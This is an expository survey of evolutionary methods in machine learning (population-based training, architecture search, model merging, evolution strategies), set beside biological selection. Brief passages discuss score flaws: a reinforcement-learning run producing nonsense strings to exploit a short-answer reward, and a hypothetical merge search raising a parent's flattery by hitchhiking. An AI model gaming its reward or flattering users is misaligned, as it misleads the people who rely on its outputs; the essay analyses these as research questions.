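In November 2026, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple wrote that population-based training had seen little use in the later stages of training language models, and they presented one of the first systematic studies. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics, programming and simulated office tasks. The population had 8 learners, each using 4 GPUs, and training took 66 to 90 hours.

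Their loop can alter more of the training setup than any of DeepMind's. On the puzzles it altered about 20 settings, including a choice between two learning algorithms, plus 35 weights for how often to practise each type of puzzle. When one learner copies another's network weights, the loop also mixes their hyperparameters, using a coin toss for each one to decide whether to keep the old value or take the donor's. This is a form of sexual recombination, which the bacteria in Lenski's flasks lacked, although the network weights still come from a single donor.

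Scores on small test sets are noisy, so the program replaces a learner only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than 5% of its score or the population's typical spread, whichever is larger. If the gap is smaller, the program may change the learner's settings but not its weights. Selection was therefore rare. In the main puzzle run, the program replaced a learner 82 times, or about 10 times for each place in the population.

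The gains depended on the starting hyperparameters. When these were well tuned, selection raised the average accuracy of the 8 learners from 75.4% to 77.6%, and the best learner hardly improved. When they were poor, learners that trained alone fell to 40.9%, while the evolving population reached 76.4%. Copying good models without changing any hyperparameters was enough to raise accuracy to 70.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying learned weights, and the rest came from the search for better hyperparameters.

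Xu and colleagues also tried a population of 16. The best score on the test set rose from 79.4% to 81.0%, and the program made 180 replacements, or about 11 for each place in the population. The comparison uses one run of each size, so some of the difference may be luck, but it fits the older pattern of a small gain for twice the compute.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) also widens the inherited description. It gives each member of the population its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared 7-billion-parameter model that never changes. Mutation and crossover act directly on the adapter weights and produce a new member in seconds. The population is divided into teachers, which set problems, and students, which solve them. Problems grew more complex as the two groups adapted to each other, whereas a single model that set its own problems settled on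 easy ones it could reliably solve. A member's success depends on what the other group has learned to do, so fitness here is less like a breeder's fixed preference than in most machine loops.

### Bigger learners, not bigger populations

The last column of the table counts copies along a line of descent, on the assumption that copying falls evenly across the population.

| Run | Population | Selection points | Generations |
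|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2017 | 32 | 200 | At most 200 |
| Image generation, 2017 | 45 | 200 | About 40 |
| Atari, 2017 | 80 | 25 to 250 | About 5 to 50 |
| Simulated bodies, 2021 | 50 | 100 | About 25 |
| XLand, 2021 (one population) | 8 | 195 | At most 24 |
| Language-model puzzles, 2026 | 8 or 16 | About 165 | 10 or 11 |

Between 2017 and 2026, the models trained with this method grew larger, but the populations and the number of generations did not increase. The language-model runs used smaller populations and fewer generations than most of the 2017 runs. The 2017 translation experiment trained 32 models on 32 graphics processors, while the main language-model runs of 2026 trained 8 models on 32 far more powerful processors.

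Even the largest of these loops is tiny by biological standards. A run with 80 Atari agents and 250 selection points would score models 20,000 times, mostly rescoring the same models after a little more training. At least two billion individuals in the human line have undergone natural selection since the split from chimpanzees.

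## Evolutionary search for network architectures

Architecture search mostly varies a network's layout, meaning which layers it has and how they connect, whereas population-based training keeps the layout fixed and adjusts the training settings. Each of the best-known architecture searches trained 15,000 to 25,000 networks, while population-based training rarely uses more than 80.

### Starting from a single layer

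Real and colleagues (2017) started their evolutionary loop with 1,000 nearly useless image classifiers. Each had one layer and no convolutions, which are small filters that a network applies to every part of an image. All good classifiers at the time relied on convolutions. The researchers started without them so that the discoveries would have to come from selection.

The contests between random pairs then ran on 250 computers, which worked in parallel without waiting for one another. Each new copy trained for 25,600 steps, and the program drew its mutation at random from eleven kinds:

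- insert or remove a convolution;
- change a convolution's filter size, its number of output channels, or its stride (how far the filter moves at a time);
- insert a one-to-one connection, or add or remove a skip connection, which carries a signal past some of the layers;
- change the learning rate;
- reset all the weights;
- change nothing, which just gives the network more training.

A large network needs more than 25,600 training steps, so a copy kept its parent's weights wherever the layers still had matching shapes. Changing the learning rate preserved all the weights, changing a filter size lost only those of the altered convolution, and a reset lost them all. Five runs with this weight inheritance averaged 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, while a run without it reached 92.2%.

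Inheritance also meant that a mediocre layout could take over the population just because it had happened to draw several "change nothing" mutations and so was better trained than its rivals. In ten smaller experiments, Real and colleagues removed this advantage by resetting every network's weights three times during the run. The populations lost accuracy after each reset but tended to end up more accurate than before.

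The best network from the five runs labelled 94.6% of the test pictures correctly. Hand-designed networks of the time ranged from about 91% to 96.7%, so the result was competitive but not a record. The five runs together took 4×10^20 FLOP, or about 9×10^19 each. The paper reports the total as the compute used for the best network, presumably because finding it took all five runs.

Real and colleagues also ran the loop without selection, so the program copied and deleted networks at random. Accuracy reached only 87.3% in the same time on the same hardware. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because the control used far less computation than the run with selection, only 2×10^17 FLOP. Random changes produced mostly small networks that trained quickly.

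Larger populations did better here too, and the paper gives a simple argument for why. Suppose a population has only two members, and one is a network that any single mutation would make worse. That network beats the other, produces an inferior mutated copy, beats the copy, and repeats this cycle forever. An improvement that needs two mutations can never appear, because a network with only the first mutation is always eliminated before it can be copied. In a larger population, an inferior network can last long enough to be copied and mutated again.

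### Ageing and AmoebaNet

The 2018 loop, which produced the classifier AmoebaNet-A, searched a narrower range of designs. People fixed the overall plan, a stack of repeated modules called cells, and the loop designed the insides of two kinds of cell. Each cell combines pairs of signals five times. For each pair, the inherited description specifies two inputs and two operations from a list of eight, and a mutation changes one input or one operation. This allows about 3×10^29 descriptions, many of them equivalent. Specifying one takes about 98 yes-or-no choices, while specifying the roughly three billion letters of the human genome would take about six billion.

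The 2018 loop also introduced ageing. It deleted the oldest network in each round, whereas the earlier loop had deleted the loser of each contest. Real and colleagues suggest that ageing helps because training is partly random, so the same layout scores a little differently each time it is trained. If the program deletes only poor scorers, one lucky network can stay for the whole run and fill the population with its offspring. With ageing, the program soon deletes every network, so a layout lasts only if its copies, which are trained afresh, keep scoring well.

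"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" tested this idea on a toy problem without networks. Each candidate was a string of zeros and ones, scored by its fraction of zeros plus random noise. Ageing never did worse than the older rule, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. In small tests with real networks, ageing did better in four of five settings, and the runs in the fifth were very short.

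Searching with small networks reduced the computation needed. The researchers then enlarged the 20 best layouts and trained them for longer. AmoebaNet-A mislabelled 3.34% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, against 3.41% for the best layout an earlier team had found with reinforcement learning. An enlarged version with 469 million parameters set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes.

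In a direct comparison across 20,000 networks, evolution reached about the same final accuracy as reinforcement learning but improved faster early on, and both beat random search. Much of the final accuracy came from the overall network design, which people had fixed in advance.

### How long a line of descent can be

The depth of the 2018 run depends on its population size, the number of networks trained and the number of processors. Suppose first that a single processor trains one network at a time. Each new network replaces the oldest, so every network stays in the population for exactly 100 births and can become a parent only during that time. A child therefore arrives at most 100 births after its parent. The run trains 19,900 networks after the initial 100, so a line of descent from the start of the run to the end has at least 19,900 / 100 = 199 steps. If parents are on average halfway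 through their stay, the gap between parent and child is about 50 births and the line has about 400 steps.

The actual run used 450 processors. If all networks take equally long to train, the other processors finish about 450 networks while one network trains. That network joins the population only when its training ends, and it may then wait up to another 100 births before the program copies it. Parent and child are therefore about 450 to 550 births apart, so the line of descent has between 19,900 / 550 and 19,900 / 450 steps, or roughly 36 to 44. The figure of about 40 generations comes from this range.

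Parallel hardware made the run short enough to be practical, but it also made the lines of descent much shorter. One processor would have needed nearly nine years to train the same 20,000 networks, but the lines would have been five to ten times as long. Once a run uses hundreds of processors, adding more increases the number of networks tried but hardly lengthens the lines.

Some networks train faster than others, and Real and colleagues speculate that this affected the outcome. A network that trains quickly can reproduce sooner, so its line may spread even if its accuracy is slightly lower. The evolved networks did need less computation than those found by reinforcement learning, which fits the idea, but the researchers did not test it further. If they are right, the loop also selected for training speed, which was not part of the score, and fitness in the biologist's sense (the number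 of copies left behind) differed slightly from fitness as the programmers defined it.

### Evolving the Transformer

Later searches turned to language and began from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) kept a population of 100 translation networks. It copied the best of 30 random members and deleted the worst of another 30, whatever its age. Each network was described by 156 fields, which allowed 7×10^115 designs. Each field had a 2.5% chance of changing when a network was copied, so a child differed from its parent in about four fields.

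The main search trained 15,000 networks on 270 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. To save computation, the program gave more training only to networks that scored above a threshold after an initial period, and more than 13,000 never passed the first threshold. The whole search took 979 million training steps. At the paper's rate of 30,000 steps an hour, that comes to about 1,360 chip-days, or five days on 270 chips. Even the shortest training took about two hours, so no line of descent could have been much longer than 60 generations.

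In smaller trial searches, So and colleagues started some populations from the Transformer and others from random designs. Within the budget of these trials, selection improved on the Transformer but could not produce a design as good from a random start. They compared designs by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The ordinary Transformer scored 4.75, searches that started from it reached 4.50, and searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23.

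A 2019 estimate put the search's carbon emissions at 284 tonnes, but *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) corrected the figure to 3.2 tonnes. It traced most of the error to two assumptions, that the search had used the large version of the Transformer and that it had trained on batches eight times their real size. Together these inflated the estimated computation about 18-fold. Correcting for the actual chips and data centre lowered the emissions estimate by a further factor of about five.

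*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) followed with a search that could change much more of the architecture. It described each model as a short program of basic operations such as add, multiply and take the maximum, so a mutation could alter the inside of components that the earlier search had treated as fixed blocks. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% broke down within five minutes of training, so the population again began as copies of the Transformer. The population held 100 programs. At each step, the best of a sample of 10 became the parent, and the oldest program was removed.

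The Primer search tried about 25,000 programs in 1,146 chip-days, or 2.1×10^21 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, the 2019 search would have used about 2.5×10^21 FLOP. The AmoebaNet search used 3,150 processor-days on older hardware, or at most about 10^21 FLOP, the total if every processor had run at full speed throughout. These amounts are small by the standards of language models. Training a single 1.9-billion-parameter Transformer for the final comparison in the Primer paper took 3×10^22 FLOP, about 14 times as much as the entire Primer search.

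Most of Primer's advantage came from squaring the output of a simple function inside each layer and blending each position in the text with the two before it. With these and some lesser changes, the 1.9-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary Transformer with a third of the training computation. The winning program also contained changes that did nothing useful, such as multiplying some internal signals by −1.12, much as useless mutations can spread in biology.

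So and colleagues also found a flaw in the Evolved Transformer. The 2019 search had scored networks after a set number of training steps, regardless of how long each step took, and it had produced a design that learned more per step but ran slowly. On a large collection of web text, that design needed 2% to 12% more computation than the ordinary Transformer to reach the same quality. The Primer search gave every program the same training time instead, so slow steps lowered the score. The earlier search had optimised its score, but the score left out speed, which the engineers also wanted. The failure was in the score and not in any learner's goals, since a translation network does not control how engineers rank it.

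### Language models as the source of mutations

Since 2025, several teams have replaced random mutation with a language model that reads a parent's code and writes a modified version. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system that designs the repeated block of a language model. One model proposes a change to part of a parent design, or a way to combine parts of two parents. A second model reviews the proposal, and others turn it into code. The system produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. The best outperformed well-known designs of comparable size on six of nine tests.

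*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, which ran 1,773 experiments on variants of DeltaNet, an alternative to the Transformer that needs less computation. Each candidate had about 20 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the experiments used about 2×10^20 FLOP in total, a tenth of the Primer search. They took 10,000 GPU-hours, and tests of promising designs at larger sizes brought the total to about 20,000.

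The program chose each parent from the ten best designs so far. After the first 200 experiments, it updated this ranking once every 50 experiments, so a line of descent could have at most about 33 steps, and most were probably far shorter. About 78% of the top designs it found after the 900th experiment had parents from the first 900.

About three quarters of the ASI-ARCH candidates beat DeltaNet on the system's tests, which random mutation could hardly have achieved. The language model could draw on summaries of about 100 research papers and the results of earlier experiments. Xu, Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the source of each design idea, and it attributed 52% to the human literature, 38% to earlier experiments and 10% to original thinking. These labels are rough, but they suggest that much of what made the candidates good came from outside the loop. In biology,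 mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and useful ones spread through selection. The number of candidates in a search like this one is therefore a poorer measure of the strength of selection than the same number in a blind search.

Searches from 2026 train even fewer candidates. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) searches for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses as brain cells do. In each round, its language model writes over 2,000 programs, about half pass the initial checks, and the system trains at most 16 of them. The whole search trained 151 architectures in 3,171 GPU-hours. *AutoBCI* (2026), which designs networks for reading brain signals, tries 8 candidates in each of 6 rounds, so a lineage has at most five parent-to-offspring steps.

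Smaller searches do not necessarily produce worse networks. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 error of 2.05%, compared with 5.4% for the best network of 2017. Its language-model search started without a human design to modify. But a relative of AmoebaNet-A had already reached 2.13% in 2018 with an improved training method, so better training explains much of the improvement since 2017.

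| Search | Networks trained | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2017 | Not reported | 9×10^19 FLOP per run |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 20,000 | 3,150 GPU-days |
| Evolved Transformer, 2019 | 15,000 | 1,360 TPU-days |
| Primer, 2021 | About 25,000 | 1,146 TPU-days |
| Genesys, 2025 | 1,062 | No total reported |
| ASI-ARCH, 2025 | 1,773 in the main search | About 420 GPU-days |
| Spiking networks, 2026 | 151 | 132 GPU-days |
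| AutoBCI, 2026 | Up to 48 | Up to 144 training runs |

### What the inherited description leaves out

In all these searches, the inherited description covers layers, connections and the operations inside them, and in the 2017 search it also included the learning rate. None includes the training objective, the quantity that gradient descent optimizes. For Primer, So and colleagues state this explicitly: "Our programs only specify model architectures and nothing else." The image classifiers all trained to reduce cross-entropy, a measure of error that is high when a network gives the correct label a low probability. People chose that measure before the run began, and mutations could not change it.

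People also defined the scores used for selection. ASI-ARCH is a slight exception, because a third of its score is a language model's rating of a design's efficiency, elegance and novelty. This rating affects which designs the program copies, but every candidate is still trained to predict text. The system also rejects any candidate whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, since an error that low probably means the network has access to the words it is supposed to predict.

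In the 2017 loop, gradient descent reduced cross-entropy while selection favored accuracy. Engineers set both measures, and selection could not change either. A change of layout can make some patterns easier to learn than others, as the wiring of a brain does, but it does not change the measure of error. The nearest equivalent in animals would be evolution that rewired the brain but left hunger and pain exactly the same. Evolving whole programs can in principle change the learning rule and the objective as well, but a search over layouts alone cannot give a learner a new goal, even a proxy goal, however many networks it trains.

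## Evolved model merging

Most of the compute in an architecture search goes into training the candidates. Evolved model merging skips this training by assembling each candidate from already trained networks, so the program can test a candidate as soon as it has built it.

### Combining finished models

Many people take a published language model, train it further on one subject and publish the result. Two of these specialist models that started from the same base model have identical layouts, so a program can average them weight by weight. The more common method subtracts the base model's weights from each specialist's to get a *task vector*, the changes made by the extra training. It then multiplies each task vector by a coefficient and adds them all to the base model's weights.

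Simply adding task vectors often fails because their changes interfere with one another. Akiba and colleagues combined two methods for reducing this interference, TIES and DARE. TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector, determines whether the specialists' combined change to each weight is positive or negative, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Each specialist then needs two settings, one for how many of its changes to keep and one for how strongly to apply them. Hobbyists had mostly found such settings by trial and error.

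Another kind of merging leaves the weights unchanged and changes the sequence of layers that the signal passes through. The signal might pass through twenty layers of one model, then three layers of another, then return to the first. Akiba and colleagues call this merging in data flow space, as opposed to mixing weights, which they call merging in parameter space.

### Six numbers and a thousand trials

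Akiba and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They started from one Japanese model and two English maths models, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from Mistral 7B. A candidate's fitness was the share of 1,069 problems it answered correctly while reasoning in Japanese.

In the parameter-space version, the inherited description was six numbers, two for each parent. The researchers also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but with so few problems to score on, the extra settings didn't notably improve the results.

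The search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard optimiser for problems with no usable gradient. It keeps no individuals from one round to the next. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings, with a centre, a width and a shape that records which settings should change together. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), another paper on merging, sets out the procedure in pseudocode. In plain terms, each round goes like this:

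1. Draw a batch of candidates at random from the distribution.
2. Build and score each one, then rank them.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, often the top half.
4. Stretch the distribution in the directions that have led to better scores.
5. Widen it if the last few moves of the centre point the same way, and narrow it if they cancel out.

Every candidate in a round therefore descends from an average of the best candidates in the previous round, and each round is one generation. Akiba and colleagues set the population size to 4 + 3 ln *n*, with the second term rounded down, where *n* is the number of settings. For six settings, this gives a population of 9. They ran 1,000 trials of one merged model each, or about 111 generations, and the models produced slightly over a million answers in total.

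The best merge solved 52.0% of a separate set of 250 problems, while its parents solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. The same merging method with standard settings reached 35.2%, so the search added 16.8 percentage points. After further training on the same 1,069 problems, the best of the parents reached 43.2%.

Only the data-flow version of the method used a population of 128 and ran for 100 generations. The program placed the two models' combined 64 layers in a sequence and repeated it three times, giving 192 slots. CMA-ES evolved a switch for each slot that included or skipped its layer, giving 2^192 possible routes. It also evolved scaling factors that adjusted the signal between layers that had not previously been adjacent. The search scored 12,800 candidates, in batches of 200 problems.

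The best route found through the parent models' layers solved 36.4% of the test problems, while the model made by merging weights alone solved 52.0%. Merging the weights first and then searching for a route through the merged model and the Japanese parent raised the score to 55.2%, but with only 250 test problems, that gain could easily be due to chance.

In a test with larger models, some of the improvement came from the merged model switching to Japanese. The maths parent had sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, which counted as wrong. The search had also skipped layer 30 of the maths parent on the first pass. When the researchers removed that layer from the parent and changed nothing else, the parent's score rose from 8% to 10%.

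### Cheaper scoring

Answering the test problems takes most of the computation. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MERGE³* that scoring the 1,000 trials took 4×10^18 FLOP. That is about a five-hundredth of the computation used in the Primer architecture search, but it would still take a single consumer graphics card 62 days. Their own method needed 7.7×10^16 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. It used a population of 25 for 7 rounds, or 175 merged models, and tested each on only 20 to 100 problems.

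A sample this small gives a noisy score, so MERGE³ corrects for this with item response theory, a statistical method from school and university testing. Each parent model first answers the full set of problems, which gives an estimate of its abilities. MERGE³ then treats a merged model's abilities as a weighted mix of its parents'. A few answers from the merged model are enough to estimate the weights, which are used to predict how it would do on the remaining problems.

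The saving reduced accuracy. On the Japanese problems, Akiba and colleagues' evolved model scored 49% in the MERGE³ team's test. The MERGE³ models scored 42% with 100 problems per candidate, after a 21-hour run, and 34% with 20 problems, after about 10 hours. Going from 30 problems to 20 saved only 15 minutes, so most of the remaining time probably went into building and loading the models.

Other methods may search such a small space more efficiently than evolution. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to predict which settings to test next, finds competitive mixing coefficients with far fewer trials. It works less well for choosing layers.

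### Keeping the population diverse

CMA-ES concentrates its search on one region of the settings, but merging works best when the parents have different strengths. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) therefore used a method called natural niches, which kept an archive of 15 models and made them compete for problems. The models that solve a problem share a limited amount of fitness, so a model gains more from solving a problem that few others can.

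To make a child, the program picks one parent for its fitness and a second that does well where the first does badly. It cuts both parents' lists of weights at a random point, then blends them in one proportion before the cut and the reverse proportion after it. The child enters the archive if it beats the worst member. In a test that merged a maths specialist with a web-shopping agent, 1,000 evaluations produced models that averaged 63.5% on the two tasks, against 49.1% for CMA-ES. But the merged models solved only 40% of the maths problems, while the maths parent had solved 74%.

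*Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) merged models specialized in coding, databases and operating systems. CycleQD keeps three grids of 15 by 15 cells, one for each skill. A model's scores on the other two skills determine its cell, and each cell keeps only the model that is best at the grid's own skill. A mediocre all-rounder can therefore survive if no model that falls in the same cell is better at that skill. The run lasted 1,200 generations, but each generation produced only one new model.

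The final model, a blend of the best from each grid, averaged 52.4%, compared with 47.0% for a single model trained on all three specialists' data. CycleQD also mutates its models by splitting the changes in each layer into components and rescaling them at random. In a simpler version of the method, this mutation raised the average from 49.4% to 51.7%, while adding random noise to the weights lowered it to 48.5%. Abrantes and colleagues left mutation out of their language-model runs because random changes work badly in large models. In these searches, almost all the useful variation came from what the parents had already learned.

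### Later runs

| Search | Population | Rounds | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, parameter space | 9 | About 111 | 1,000 |
| Akiba and colleagues, data flow space | 128 | 100 | 12,800 |
| CycleQD | Up to 675 cells | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| MERGE³ | 25 | 7 | 175 |
| Natural niches | 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The later searches in the table all evaluated fewer models than the data-flow search of 2024. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues normally used 10 models for 10 rounds, with 200 questions per task. Performance kept improving as they increased the population to as many as 40. *EvoGM* (2026), which trains a generator to propose merges, lists a population of 20.

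Other recent work has evolved more settings or merged larger models. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first trained ten slightly different versions of a small model for seven steps each, then used CMA-ES to search for the best way to combine the changes. The search covered 960 coefficients and scored each candidate on 600 problems. The formula that gave a population of 9 for six settings gives only 24 for 960. The combined model was about 1% better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it took 10% fewer gradient steps.

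*Darwin Family* (2026) presents eight merged models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, each described by 14 numbers. One of them beat its parent by 1.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about three of the test's 198 hard science questions.

### No learning between rounds

In these searches, once the program builds a merged model, the model's weights stay fixed until the program keeps it, discards it or merges it again. Gu and colleagues use gradient descent only before the search begins. In Zhang and colleagues' succession step, models "learn" from the best member of the population and from the failures of the worst, but this step is arithmetic on weights, and no model trains on a task or receives a reward during it.

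An evolved goal such as hunger works by guiding what an animal learns. In a merging search, there is no learning for a built-in reward to guide. The settings under selection specify how much of each parent model to use, so they do not encode a reward either.

A merged model can still behave as if it had goals. The web-shopping agent takes up to seven steps to find a product that fits a request, and it can adapt to what it sees. This is a kind of learning, although it doesn't change the weights. But the parent acquired this ability through gradient descent on an objective that people chose. Most of the computation also went into training rather than merging. The Japanese parent that Akiba and colleagues used had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which took about 4×10^21 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a thousand times as much as scoring the merges.

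Models can be trained between merges. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) ran three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. Each lineage trained on one new skill per generation and passed on its learned weights. Lineages that always merged with one another reached an accuracy of 0.65 and then collapsed to 0.27, while lineages that never merged finished at 0.80. Lineages that could refuse a harmful merge did about as well as those that never merged. This evolutionary loop includes an inner training loop, but people chose what the models trained on, and three lineages are a very small population.

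Merging allows recombination, so it may increase the information that selection passes on per generation. In separate tests with small models, Gilestro merged three specialists and got an average accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best parent.

### Selection among the parents' dispositions

Even without learning, selection could favour one parent's dispositions over another's. Each of the six settings in the parameter-space search applies to a whole parent, so increasing the weight on a parent's maths also increases the weight on its other habits. If the parent that is best at maths also tends to flatter users, the search would probably give it more weight, and the merged model would flatter more even though the score didn't include flattery. Biologists call the equivalent in genomes hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

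There is good evidence that merged models keep traits the search did not select for. Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators and scored the merged models only on Japanese prompts, but the final model still handled English prompts. One of its parents had also been trained on human preferences between images, so it may have inherited some of those preferences. Akiba and colleagues warn that their merged models inherit the parents' limitations, including answers that lack logical coherence.

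Gilestro found that merging did the most damage when two parents had learned contradictory conventions, such as one answering a type of question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". A merged model cannot follow both. Parents' preferences might conflict in the same way, and if one preference improved the score, selection could determine which survived.

So a merging search could produce a model whose goals differ from what its score measures. But the search would mostly select among goals that gradient descent had already put into two or three parent models, perhaps combining them in new proportions. This is a much weaker process than the biological evolution that produced hunger, and it is no evidence that selection on this scale can create a new drive.

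The counterargument is stronger for the public supply of models as a whole, where people do train models between merges. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that selection there acts on whole trained models, and that gradient descent within one model corresponds to an animal's development. Gilestro puts the number of models on the sharing site Hugging Face at over three million, though most descend from a few base models. Descendants can also inherit training recipes, so the training objective can change between generations, unlike in a merging search. But engineers make most of those changes deliberately, and they usually know what goal they want the model to have.

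## The largest machine loops: evolution strategies, program evolution and artificial life

None of the loops described so far has scored more than about 25,000 candidates. Other kinds of loop have scored millions, and one has scored roughly a trillion. These counts begin to overlap with biological ones, although the matching numbers often measure different things.

### One parent and its copies

An evolution strategy trains a network's weights without calculating gradients. The method dates from the 1970s, and Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to much larger networks than before. Their program keeps one network and repeats four steps:

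1. Make many copies of the network and add a small random change to every weight in each copy.
2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record its score.
3. Multiply each copy's random change by its score, and average the results.
4. Move the original network a small step in the direction of that average, and delete the copies.

The new weights are θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where θ is the old weights, α the step size, n the number of copies, σ the scale of the random changes, Fᵢ the score of copy i and εᵢ the random change in that copy.

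For example, a network might have only two weights, x and y, both at zero, and a score of 3x + y. Four copies with weights (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) score 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. The formula's average is (3, 1), which is exactly how fast the score rises with each weight. This gives the gradient without differentiating the score. The network then moves to a point that none of the copies occupied.

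Using 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues took 10 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. The same task took about 11 hours on 18 cores. Training on the game Pong took only about 100 updates, each of which is one generation.

Later papers give different figures for how many copies Salimans and colleagues used per round. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440, the same as the number of cores. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give 10,000, which is the setting in the code Salimans and colleagues released. One core can test several copies per round, so the larger figure is probably right for at least some runs.

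### How good an estimate the copies give

Zhang, Clune and Stanley measured how closely such an average follows the true gradient. They trained a network with about 3.3 million weights to read handwritten digits, using 10,000 copies per round, and also calculated the exact gradient. The average had a correlation of only 3.9% with the exact gradient. The network still reached 97.0% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, compared with 98.7% for ordinary gradient descent. When they added the right amount of random noise to ordinary gradient descent, its learning curve became almost identical to that of the evolution strategy.

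A simple geometric estimate gives the same 3.9%. If a program tries k random directions in a space of d dimensions, and k is much smaller than d, its estimate of the gradient has a correlation of about √(k/d) with the true one. Salimans and colleagues tested copies in mirrored pairs, adding each random change to one copy and subtracting it from the other. If the digit experiment did the same, its 10,000 copies covered 5,000 directions. That gives a correlation of √(5,000/3,274,634), or 3.9%, and quadrupling the population would only double it.

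Sarkar and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of scores, the update converges to the gradient at the parent network as the number of weights grows, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) also classes evolution strategies as gradient-based methods.

Unlike gradient descent, an evolution strategy improves the average score of a whole neighbourhood of networks, so it favours networks that still score well after small random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, think this also makes the method less likely to exploit flaws in a score. When they trained a language model to give short answers, a standard reinforcement learning method sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The evolution strategy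 never produced them, but the training set had only two questions, so this is weak evidence about larger tasks.

### From one copy to a million

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest run fitted on a single graphics processor.

The difficulty with large populations is memory. An 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix has 67 million entries, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a new random number for every entry in every copy. Sarkar and colleagues build each copy's change by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of them, which takes only 16,384 numbers. The processor does the parent's share of the calculation in the ordinary way for all the copies, then adds a small correction for each. A population of a million therefore needs only one complete network and a million small corrections to it. According to *EGGROLL,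 Unrolled* (2026), this shortcut hardly reduces the quality of the estimate for wide matrices. By its formula, the variance for a matrix of this size rises by about 0.05%.

The largest population reached a test error of 3.40 bits per character, and a population of 2 did much worse. A Transformer trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step reached 3.58, but the largest population used about 180 times as much processor time. A very large population can therefore train a language model from scratch, but the two models had different designs, so the comparison does not show that evolution learns better than gradient descent.

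In other runs in the same paper, raising the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference when each step used only four passages of text. With more text per step, the larger population did better. This would be expected if the copies were estimating a gradient, because a small sample of text limits how useful even a perfect estimate can be. The model had about 4.9 million weights, so by the geometric rule a million copies would give a correlation of roughly 0.3 at best.

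Fine-tuning a trained model can work with far fewer copies. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per update on models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 500 updates on an arithmetic puzzle and 1,000 on the short-answer task. The puzzle run tested 15,000 altered models in total and raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5%. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), this result overturned a long-held belief that the method needs thousands of copies.

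Fine-tuning works with thirty directions, although so few should give an almost worthless estimate of the gradient in a space of billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it works because fine-tuning has few dimensions that matter, however many weights the model has. They also compared the sizes of the weight changes on the puzzle with those of a random walk, and for most models the two were nearly the same. In biological terms, nearly all the change was drift, and the small part due to selection had a large effect on the score.

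The minimum population may be even lower than 30. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that training has succeeded with a population of 1 when the score is a graded measure of prediction error. But when each answer counts only as right or wrong, two copies often tie, and a tied round provides no information. They attribute much of the disagreement over population size to the kind of score and how programs rescale it.

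### What a population of a million means here

A million copies is about the usual effective population size of the fruit fly. But each fly carries variants that have built up over many generations, and two useful mutations can spread from different flies at the same time and later meet in one descendant. In an evolution strategy, every copy is one random change away from the same parent, and the program deletes all the copies at the end of the round, so only one line of descent survives.

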